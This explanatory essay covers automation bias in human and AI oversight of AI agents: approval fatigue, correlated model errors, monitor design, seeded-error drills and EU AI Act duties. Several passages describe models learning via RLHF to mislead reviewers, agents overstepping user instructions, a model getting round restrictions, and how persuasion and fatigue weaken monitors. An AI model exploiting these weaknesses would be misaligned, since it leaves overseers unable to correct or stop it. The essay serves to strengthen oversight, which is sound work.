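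Debate was less reliable when the judge was an AI, which would be the case if a firm gave the overseer's job to a model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, but the accuracy of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Human judges can also be swayed. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found in a study of 369 people that slanted arguments moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

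### No test of advice about remedies

Participants in all these experiments judged whether an answer, sentence or claim was right. None had to decide what to do about a faulty AI system. A search of recent preprints found no 2026 study in which people used an AI's advice to choose between remedies for an AI system, although one may exist elsewhere.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of AI agents. Participants missed small but important errors when they had a long record of the agent's steps. A display focused on the steps gave them useful context but could also give them a reason to trust a wrong result.

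Other experiments asked people to approve or block an agent's next action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions that appeared in permission prompts, depending on the permission system. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 such decisions using one of four displays. The displays differed in how much they showed about the rules, the agent's earlier actions and their combined consequences, but none recommended a remedy.

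Blocking an action is a real intervention, but it does not require comparing several remedies, which the duty engineer may have to do.

It is also unclear what an evidence-only display would contain in her case. For a factual claim, the display can show quotations that support or contradict it. To choose a remedy, she would need to know which other programs use the agent's credentials, what would stop working if she revoked them, and how much of the leak each remedy would prevent. She cannot check the last of these by reading the log, because it is a prediction.

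## Which findings carry over to the oversight of AI agents?

Nobody appears to have tested how people respond to advice about remedies for AI systems, so the duty engineer's firm has to reason from studies of pilots, doctors and fact-checkers. The main finding of those studies is that people check a tool less when it is usually right. This should also apply to an engineer who reads session logs, since nothing obvious protects her from it. But her job differs from a pilot's or a doctor's in ways that affect how much harm this does, and most of those differences increase the harm.

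### More requests than people can review

Each pilot in the icing experiment flew 20 approaches, whereas permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, compared with 93% in figures Anthropic published in March 2026.

Many users have also configured the agent to prompt them less often. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

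Experienced users are more likely to let the agent work alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at around 9% of its work steps instead of 5%. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. That could be a better use of their attention, but the figures don't measure whether they stepped in at the right moments.

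To measure how often people approve something dangerous, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

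The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than the duty engineer would. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace the prompts with an automated check. The decline over a session may not be entirely due to fatigue, because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Even so, testers who had seen few prompts approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so giving people fewer prompts might not be enough to make them careful.

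In responses to a US government consultation in 2026, Anthropic and Perplexity identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. Researchers, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 similarly concluded that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. They said organisations should decide which actions need human approval based on how risky and reversible those actions are, and relax the requirements only as an agent proves reliable.

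### When more oversight makes a system less safe

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simple model to show how asking for too many approvals could backfire. An automated guard gives each of an agent's proposed actions a risk score. It allows actions below a threshold and *escalates* the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, a fixed number of reviews. Each review beyond that lowers her chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

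Suppose her capacity is 25 and the one dangerous action is the 35th she sees. She has an 80% chance of catching it. If the guard becomes more cautious and sends her 20 more harmless actions first, the dangerous one is now the 55th, and her chance drops to 40%.

A guard can fail by escalating too few actions, which lets dangerous ones through, or too many, which tires the reviewer until she lets dangerous ones through. Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them deliberately hard to judge.

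| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a simulation with no human reviewers. As Turan points out, the pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers get steadily worse, and a study of real reviewers would have to establish how fast that happens. The model also leaves out rest breaks and assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, while Anthropic's testers were very far from perfect.

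Under the model, the duty engineer could probably manage 40 recommendations a week. That is eight per working day, which is below the lowest capacity in the table if she starts each day fresh. At 400 a week, or 80 a day, an engineer with a capacity of 25 would catch about 65% of the dangerous sessions among them, assuming those sessions were spread evenly through the day.

Now suppose a filter sends her only the 40 sessions it rates riskiest each day. She would catch 94% of the dangerous sessions that reached her. If those 40 included 90% of all the dangerous sessions, she would catch about 85% overall. If the filter did no better than chance, they would include only half, and she would catch 47%. The filter has to pass on at least 69% of the dangerous sessions to be worth using. Some of the AI reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues tested were so poor at ranking good work above bad that they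 might not manage this.

Overseeing agents also differs from the cockpit because whether an action is too risky to allow is partly a matter of judgement, unlike the presence of ice on the tailplane. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions as safe and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might disagree less or more than these simulated ones. If they disagree at all, an engineer who stops checking the tool's recommendations also adopts the attitude to risk built into them, which may not be her firm's.

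### Mistakes that the agent and the tool share

A recommender for AI agents may make the same mistakes as the agent it monitors, because both may run on the same language model or on models trained on much of the same text. If the agent fails to flag a step that would expose passwords, the recommender may fail to flag it too. An icing aid's errors, by contrast, are unrelated to the faults of the aircraft.

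Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have led them to agree a third of the time. On a larger leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

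Models from the same company agreed only 2 to 7 percentage points more often after the researchers accounted for other factors. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. The duty engineer's firm could therefore buy its recommender from a different supplier and still have much of the problem.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had given the same answer.

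Adding more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority did not always choose that answer. Some of the shortfall may come from giving weaker models an equal vote.

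These figures describe only cases where both models have already failed, so they don't show how often two models fail on the same question. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 would mean the errors were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell exactly together. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, though on different questions.

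A simple calculation shows what such a correlation could do to oversight. Suppose the agent overlooks 10% of the security problems in its work, and the recommender also misses 10% of them. Let *m* be this miss rate and *r* the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss a given problem is:

Pr(both miss) = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation between their misses | Problems that both miss | Share of the agent's oversights that the recommender catches |
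|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% | 21% |

If the agent's misses and the recommender's misses were unrelated, 10 problems in every 1,000 would get past both. With a correlation of 0.77, 79 would. The firm might still consider the recommender excellent, because it would catch 90% of all problems in a general test, but it would catch only about a fifth of the 100 problems that the agent had missed. The 0.77 comes from forecasting and is only an illustration here. A firm would have to measure the correlation for its own agent and recommender by testing the recommender on mistakes that the agent has actually made.

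Deference is considerably more dangerous when models make the same mistakes. The engineer can improve on the tool only if she catches enough of its errors to make up for the good advice she rejects, and a person is more likely than a second model to catch the errors that the first tends to make. In the study of medical diagnoses described earlier, people and AI did better together because their errors differed. The engineer's firm loses that benefit if she approves whatever the recommender proposes and never opens a session it didn't flag.

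### Advice trained to be accepted

The aids in the icing experiments did not learn from whether pilots followed them. A recommender built on a language model might, because records of which recommendations overseers accept are plentiful and easy to collect as training data. Mitchell and colleagues' concern that agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve would then apply to the recommender too.

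Suppose the engineer accepts 70% of short recommendations and 85% of those with a long, confident explanation, whether or not the recommendations are right. The model will learn to write long, confident explanations. If 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, she will accept an average of 8.5 of the wrong ones instead of 7, and the tool will be no more accurate than before. This assumption about her behavior is realistic, since experiments by Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations raised people's trust.

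The most direct evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train models to give answers that people rate highly. The researchers gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, and compared answers from before and after this training. The training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programming problems.

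The models became misleading even though nobody had intended it. But the participants had little time, and the models are now old and weren't recommending what to do with a faulty system. The result shows that training on approval can have this effect, but not how large the effect would be for a particular recommender. A maker who trained its tool on checked outcomes would avoid much of the problem but would have far fewer examples to train on.

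Agents can also persuade without any special training, because they explain what they are doing as they work. In Claude Code's automated check, a model approves or blocks each command after seeing only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic hid the agent's explanations from this model to keep the agent from talking it into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the model was worse at catching actions that overstepped the user's instructions when it could also read the agent's explanations and the results of its commands. Anthropic added both at once, so the tests do not show how much of the decline was due to persuasion.

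A firm could similarly show its engineer the agent's commands and their effects before any explanation, which would resemble the evidence-only display that helped inexperienced raters in the study by Jain and colleagues. An agent trying to escape oversight could deliberately use persuasion and exploit fatigue, but defences against such agents are a separate subject.

### Fast stops and slow decisions

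Pilots have about five seconds to respond to a collision warning, and the aircraft then needs time to climb or descend. Software can stop much sooner after someone gives the order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that tracks jobs running on the company's research computers and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes how Control Room works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they either raise an alert or pause the job by sending its identification number to Control Room, which then refuses the job's next request for output from the model. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate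 this delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all such requests until it is working again.

With a stop this fast, the human decision may account for most of the delay. Suppose the duty engineer needs ten minutes to notice an alert, read the log and order a halt. The agent keeps running for up to 10 minutes and 35 seconds, and an instantaneous halt would shorten that by only about 6%. If she instead approved the tool's recommendation after 30 seconds without reading the log, the agent would stop after about a minute. Deferring to the tool therefore removes a larger share of the delay when the stop mechanism is faster.

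Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, writes that OpenAI had reason to revise its procedures after a model got round its restrictions and an alert failed to produce the expected stop. Whatever went wrong in that case, a system that halts a job in 35 seconds also needs a person or a monitor to trigger it.

Deferring to a recommendation to pause an agent is less dangerous than deferring to one in a cockpit, because the engineer can restart the agent later, whereas a pilot has to keep flying while working out what is wrong. The firm could therefore let the monitor pause an agent automatically and have the engineer decide only whether to resume it, which goes further than having her suspend it first and check afterwards.

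This arrangement has its own risks. A pause cannot recover passwords that have already left the firm, and pausing some agents delays work that other people are waiting for. If needless pauses were frequent, the engineer would get many requests to resume, and might approve them as automatically as Claude Code's users approve commands. She would then restart agents that the monitor had been right to stop.

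### When the overseer is also an AI

A firm that receives more alerts than people can read may give the overseer's job to another AI, which does not get tired. In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that both it and the human testers were given, and its rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. But an AI overseer, like a human one, can rely too much on another tool's output.

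Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied this with language models that looked for security flaws in computer code. They used 916 pairs of functions, which are short sections of a program. Each pair consisted of a function with a flaw and a repaired version of it. The models also received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true, but the researchers made up two kinds of false ones:

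- A *false assurance* claimed that a flawed function contained the safety check it was missing.
- A *false alarm* claimed that a repaired function was missing the safety check it contained.

False assurances did more damage than false alarms. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flaws when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised its accuracy on the repaired functions from 67% to 79%. The model looked for the check when told it was missing, and usually found it, but had no reason to look when told the check was there, and often repeated that claim as fact.

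Liu and Gao then recorded their predictions and tested seven more models. Four of the seven found significantly fewer flaws when they received false assurances, and the share of flaws found by the two worst affected fell by 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce the accuracy of any of the eleven model configurations in the study. False assurances hardly affected a few models, most of which judged nearly every function to be flawed anyway.

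The models could often have discovered that the assurances were false. When the researchers asked the DeepSeek model only to verify each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The assurances may still have been somewhat harder to refute, because finding a check that exists is easier than establishing that there isn't one anywhere. Among 57 pairs that allowed a comparison, the model refuted every false claim in 36 of the assurance cases and 48 of the alarm cases.

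Telling a model to be sceptical did not reliably help. In early tests, the DeepSeek model found 82% of flaws when the assurances were presented as claims to verify, up from 64%. On new functions, the share rose from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. A separate checking step worked better. The model first compared each claim with the code, then received the notes again with the refuted claims listed as contradicted by the code. On 300 new pairs, this raised its detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

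The model that approves actions in Claude Code has a similar weakness. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent tried to go beyond what the user wanted, and it approved 17% of them. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

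This kind of deference differs from what Skitka found in her written scenarios, where students favoured whichever source called for action. An AI overseer might carefully check a recommendation to "suspend the agent" but accept "no action needed" without checking. If so, a firm that replaced its engineer with an AI might see fewer needless suspensions but more missed leaks. Liu and Gao's models judged isolated functions and did not choose remedies for a running agent, so the firm would need to test its own overseer with both kinds of wrong message before relying on it.

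## How can deference be measured and reduced?

The share of recommendations that an overseer accepts is the easiest figure for a firm to collect, but it is a poor measure of deference. Suppose the tool sends the duty engineer 40 recommendations in a week and 4 of them are wrong. An acceptance rate of 90% could mean that she rejected the 4 wrong ones, or that she rejected 4 correct ones and accepted every mistake.

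Regulators have sometimes treated frequent agreement with an AI system as a warning sign. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, asked organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, because the law may then treat their decisions as fully automated (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found similar warnings in other official guidance. He objects that more disagreement does not necessarily improve decisions, since people usually make them worse when they override algorithms. An engineer could also satisfy a rule against frequent agreement by rejecting a few recommendations at random.

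Her rejections are more informative. On a task with two options, her review raises accuracy only if more than half of her rejections are justified. She rejects few recommendations, so the firm can investigate those with fairly little effort. But her rejections don't show how many wrong recommendations she accepted. To find that out, the firm must either investigate the accepted recommendations as well or plant some errors itself.

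### Seeded error tests

Seeded error tests count how many planted mistakes reviewers catch in their normal work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of this kind for AI advice, called a reliance drill. An investigator alters the AI's output by hand or instructs the model to make a convincing mistake. In one example, GPT-4o Mini usually connects a certain heart sound with the correct heart defect, but when instructed to mislead, it names a different condition and gives a plausible reason. A user who reports the mistake passes the drill. Reliance drills are based on phishing tests, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails.

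Hunter and colleagues give only hypothetical examples and name no organisation that has run a drill. Anthropic's study with planted dangerous commands was similar to a drill, but its participants were paid recruits rather than reviewers doing their usual jobs.

Suppose the duty engineer's firm seeds 60 wrong recommendations and its engineers catch 24. The catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 53%. This is enough to show that the engineers miss many errors, but not to tell whether a new display has raised the rate from 40% to 45%. At two seeded errors a week, the test would take 30 weeks.

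A low catch rate can occur without deference, because some errors are hard for anyone to spot. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone, so the firm also needs to know how well its engineers do alone. It could give the same 60 sessions, without the recommendations, to other engineers chosen at random. If they decide correctly in 42 of the 60, or 70%, the difference of 30 percentage points between the groups estimates how much the wrong advice reduced accuracy. The 95% interval for that difference is about 12 to 45 points.

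The tool is still well worth having, although its mistakes do a good deal of damage. Suppose the firm's engineers are right 97% of the time when the tool's advice is correct, and 80% of the time on the same sessions without advice. If the tool is right in 90% of cases, engineers who use it make the right decision about 91% of the time overall (0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 40%), compared with 79% for engineers who work without it.

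### Objections to testing people this way

Reviewers who know about the test may behave differently. A firm is unlikely to keep the programme secret for long, but it can hide when the drills happen. A more serious problem is that seeding makes errors more common. A tool that is right 99% of the time makes about two mistakes in five weeks at the engineer's workload. Adding two a week raises the error rate from 1% to nearly 6%. People check more carefully when errors are common, so the test would probably overstate how many mistakes they catch in normal conditions. A firm might choose to seed errors permanently for this reason, to keep its reviewers alert.

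Hunter and colleagues imagine a much lower rate in their medical example, where an AI drafts doctors' emails to patients and introduces a mistake into about one in a thousand. Mistakes this rare would barely change what the doctors expect, but a hospital would need 60,000 emails to collect 60 results.

The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. Hunter and colleagues say the mistakes should not be too obvious but must be serious enough to matter. A firm could reuse its own tool's past mistakes instead of guessing what a realistic error looks like. The firm also needs a separate test for omission errors, such as staging leaks and suppressing the alerts. An engineer who opens only flagged sessions would miss all of these leaks.

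Someone might also act on the planted mistake. In the email example, the system could stop doctors from sending anything during a drill. For the duty engineer, the approval button could record her answer without suspending the agent. Planting "no action needed" on a real leak would be reckless, so the firm should use a copy of an old session for that test. Hunter and colleagues think some settings, such as nuclear command and control, are too dangerous for any live test. Organisations in those settings would have to run drills in a separate training environment, which is safer but less realistic.

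Drills can also harm staff. Hunter and colleagues mention that people may become anxious about being tricked, or switch to unmonitored AI tools to avoid the drills. They suggest warning people who fail a drill and training those who keep failing. But one failure is weak evidence about an individual, because even a very good reviewer who catches 80% of errors will fail one drill in five.

Reviewers may also over-correct. If the firm penalises engineers only for accepting seeded errors, their safest response is to reject more recommendations, including correct ones, so the firm also has to score how they handle correct recommendations. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial that would detect over-correction, in which at least about 150 medical students would answer exam questions. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two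 drills with feedback. If the third group scored lower overall than the second, the drills would have made people too suspicious. Hunter and colleagues report no results from such a trial.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing has the most experimental evidence of any countermeasure, but the evidence is mixed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

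Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. Others met one of three forcing designs:

- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to make their own choice first and could then change it.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

The table gives the results for the first choice, which ingredient to remove.

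| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced deference, but people who used the AI with forcing still did much worse than people without AI on the questions the AI got wrong. For the complete decision, which included choosing the replacement, workers followed the wrong advice 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

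Forcing also left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so if people corrected more of the AI's errors, they must have done worse when it was right. By a rough calculation from the published, adjusted averages, workers were right about 72% of the time when the AI was right and they saw its explanation immediately, but only about 67% with forcing. This suggests that forcing made people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. That could be a good trade-off for rollbacks, where accepting a needless recommendation does a lot of harm, but a poor one for suspensions.

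Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefits were uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking went from getting 2% of complete decisions right to 11%, while others did not improve significantly. Workers who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A firm that chose its design by staff preference might therefore pick one that protects poorly against the AI's errors.

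A later experiment is closer to the duty engineer's work because participants reviewed what an AI intended to do. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five AI-assisted writing tasks. For each task they saw the AI's plan and draft, and three of the five tasks contained planted errors. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Another considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third did both, and a control group did neither.

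People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who considered alternatives accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, linked the assumptions exercise to less accurate feedback than no exercise. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that either set of questions works. Participants judged the what-if questions more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design by its popularity.

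Forcing methods have not reliably helped professionals either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three such methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* reports that some studies have found forcing can make automation bias worse. In the heart-sound experiment, deciding first made no difference to overall accuracy.

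The results may be mixed partly because forcing gives people time and a reason to think, but no new information. Someone who can't tell a faulty plan from a sound one won't learn to by waiting 30 seconds. A pause might be more useful to the duty engineer than to a worker looking at a photograph of a meal, because she can use the time to check a log.

Deciding first also gives the firm a record of the engineer's own judgement, from which it can calculate how often the tool changed a right decision into a wrong one and how often it did the reverse. But if she needs ten minutes to read a log and choose a remedy, doing so before seeing each recommendation would take nearly seven hours a week at 40 recommendations. At 400 it would be impossible, so the firm would have to reserve the procedure for the most disruptive remedies.

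### Explanations, warnings and reasons that can be checked

On their own, explanations often increase deference, although they are a popular remedy for it. Green reviews experiments in which explanations led people to trust an algorithm's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. In one case, the explanations were unrelated to how the algorithm worked. He also cites evidence that people were less able to notice a model's mistakes when they could see how it worked.

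Explanations do help when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This matches the earlier maze example. For the duty engineer, a paragraph about suspicious behaviour adds little, but a link to the exact log line where the agent contacted an outside server lets her look for herself. Jain and colleagues' evidence-only display worked on the same principle, at least for inexperienced raters.

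Warnings are easy to give but seem to achieve almost nothing. Green notes that automation bias has persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. A general warning doesn't help an engineer decide which of today's 40 recommendations to question.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, worries about text that looks like an explanation but serves only to win approval. He proposes recording the options, recommendation, rationale, and confidence for every consequential choice, along with a *falsifier*, a condition that would overturn the recommendation. The duty engineer's message might then read, "Suspend the agent, 85% confident. Withdraw this if the outside server belongs to our backup supplier." She could check the supplier's address in a minute.

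Lumbroso accepts that a model can invent a falsifier as easily as a reason, but points out that a reader can test a stated condition, and an invented one may fail. The tool could still state a condition that is easy to satisfy and omit the one that matters. His examples come mainly from his own software projects, where a skilled person might have got good results anyway, so nobody yet knows whether falsifiers would reduce deference.

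### Offering several remedies

The tool could list the options with their likely consequences instead of proposing one remedy. The table compares four options using the same losses as earlier, such as 20 units for a leak and 1 for a suspension. Each entry is the expected loss, so lower is better.

| Remedy | 20% chance of a leak | 85% chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4.0 | 17.0 |
| Cut network access | 1.5 | 5.4 |
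| Suspend the agent | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Roll back the day's changes | 10.8 | 13.4 |

With this list, the engineer can see that choosing between cutting network access and suspending the agent matters much less than avoiding a needless rollback. She can also redo the comparison with her own estimate of the harm a leak would do.

An overseer given the list can still defer to the tool. She might take whichever option comes first or has the lowest number, and the numbers are predictions that she cannot verify from the log. If the tool leaves out a remedy, she may find it harder to think of, as the helicopter pilots did with the better route. The list also takes longer to read. In the closest test of this idea, those pilots made no better choices with a display of possible turns and their consequences than with a plain map.

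### Practising without the tool

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate overseers to protect their attention, train them to recognise fatigue, and set up ways to preserve their knowledge of the work. They derived these proposals from research on automation and did not test them. But the trouble the airline pilots had with navigation they no longer practised is a good argument for preserving that knowledge.

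The duty engineer's firm could hide the tool's advice on a random 4 of her 40 cases each week and have her investigate them and choose a remedy herself. Over a year, this would give her about 200 cases of practice at investigating and comparing remedies. The firm could also use these cases to measure how well she decides without advice, which is the comparison needed for the seeded error test. Because the cases are chosen at random, they should be about as difficult as the ones that come with advice.

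In the worked example, engineers were right 91% of the time with advice and 79% without it, so hiding the advice on 4 cases a week would cause about one extra wrong decision every two weeks. The firm could avoid many of these errors by showing the engineer the recommendation after she writes down her own decision, then letting her change her decision. It should not hide advice about remedies where even a short delay is dangerous.

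Nobody has established how much practice is enough. Four practice cases a week may maintain an overseer's ability to read a log but give her no experience of a rare emergency, for which she would need simulated cases. Practice without feedback could also entrench bad habits, so someone has to check afterwards whether her decisions were right.

### Letting the tool act when mistakes are cheap

All of these measures take up the engineer's attention, so the firm has to decide where she should focus it. The firm can reduce the demand on her by letting the tool carry out remedies without asking her first when they do little damage and are easy to undo.

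Suppose that 30 of a week's 40 recommendations are suspensions and 10 are rollbacks, and the chance of a real leak is 85% in each case. At the average savings calculated earlier, reading all 30 suspension logs before acting would save 4.5 units (0.15 each), while reading the 10 rollback logs would save 15 units (1.5 each) in a third of the time. An engineer with time for only 10 logs should therefore read the rollback logs and let the suspensions go ahead automatically, because approving suspensions without reading their logs would delay them without adding any protection.

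The firm needs to check carefully whether a remedy is reversible. The original message, "suspend the agent and revoke its credentials", combines two actions, and the first is easier to reverse. The firm can usually restart a suspended agent if it saved the agent's progress. Revoking the credentials stops every other program that uses them, and restoring those programs may take hours. The firm should therefore separate the two actions, letting the tool suspend the agent at once but asking the engineer before revoking the credentials.

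Letting the tool act automatically does not eliminate deference, because the overseer may still approve restarts without reading the logs. The tool's errors are also harder to notice, because nobody reviews each suspension beforehand. The firm could investigate a random sample of suspensions afterwards and withdraw the tool's permission to act if too many prove needless. Small interruptions can also add up. If each needless suspension does 1 unit of harm, ten do as much harm as one needless rollback.

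This argument rests on the arithmetic and on assumed costs, not on a trial that compared automatic action with human approval. It also applies only to commission errors, because if the tool misses a leak, there is no recommendation to automate.

### What European law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires anyone who supplies a high-risk AI system to enable its overseers to understand its limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. When a system identifies people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match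 before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. Law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 14. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

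The AI Act's requirement of awareness is modest, given how little warnings have achieved. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also argues that the duty falls on the wrong party. The Act makes the *provider*, which develops the system, responsible for enabling awareness. But automation bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, the *deployer*, and some of its causes are there too, such as how the work is arranged. The deployer must assign oversight to competent people but has no matching duty about automation bias. A provider can put a clear notice on every recommendation, but it can't stop a deployer from giving one engineer 400 recommendations a week.

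Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the rule to be hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer deferred too much, an authority would have to know what the right decision was, and in many cases nobody does. Seeded error tests could help, because the organisation that plants an error knows the right answer in advance. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards that will accompany the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. A standard could go further and require seeded error tests.

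The duty engineer's firm may not be affected. The Act's high-risk category mainly covers safety components of regulated products and sensitive uses such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, so a tool that watches ordinary coding agents would probably fall outside it. There is also a gap when the overseen system is high-risk, such as a program that reads hospital scans. Article 14 refers to over-reliance on that program's output, but it does not clearly cover over-reliance on a separate tool that advises the overseer about the program, unless that tool counts as part of the high-risk system or as high-risk itself.

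### Can a human check make things worse?

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made only by a machine, and others call for human discretion or "meaningful" human review. He argues that most evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect. The policies may do harm by making it acceptable to use algorithms that would otherwise face more scrutiny.

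One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consider a program's estimate of a defendant's risk at sentencing. The court had doubts about the program's errors and biases, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this incoherent, because the score can only improve sentences if it changes some of them, and it serves no purpose if it may only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway. He also cites evidence that judges often detain people whom such programs recommended releasing, and that they override the programs more harshly with Black defendants.

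Human review can also shift blame from the people who set up a system to the people who review its output. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. But the department's leaders had chosen to use a system that, by the chief's account, was wrong 96% of the time. Similarly, if the duty engineer approves a disastrous rollback, the record will show her name, not the name of the manager who decided that one person could review 400 recommendations a week. Gaube and colleagues call this danger an illusion of control, in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

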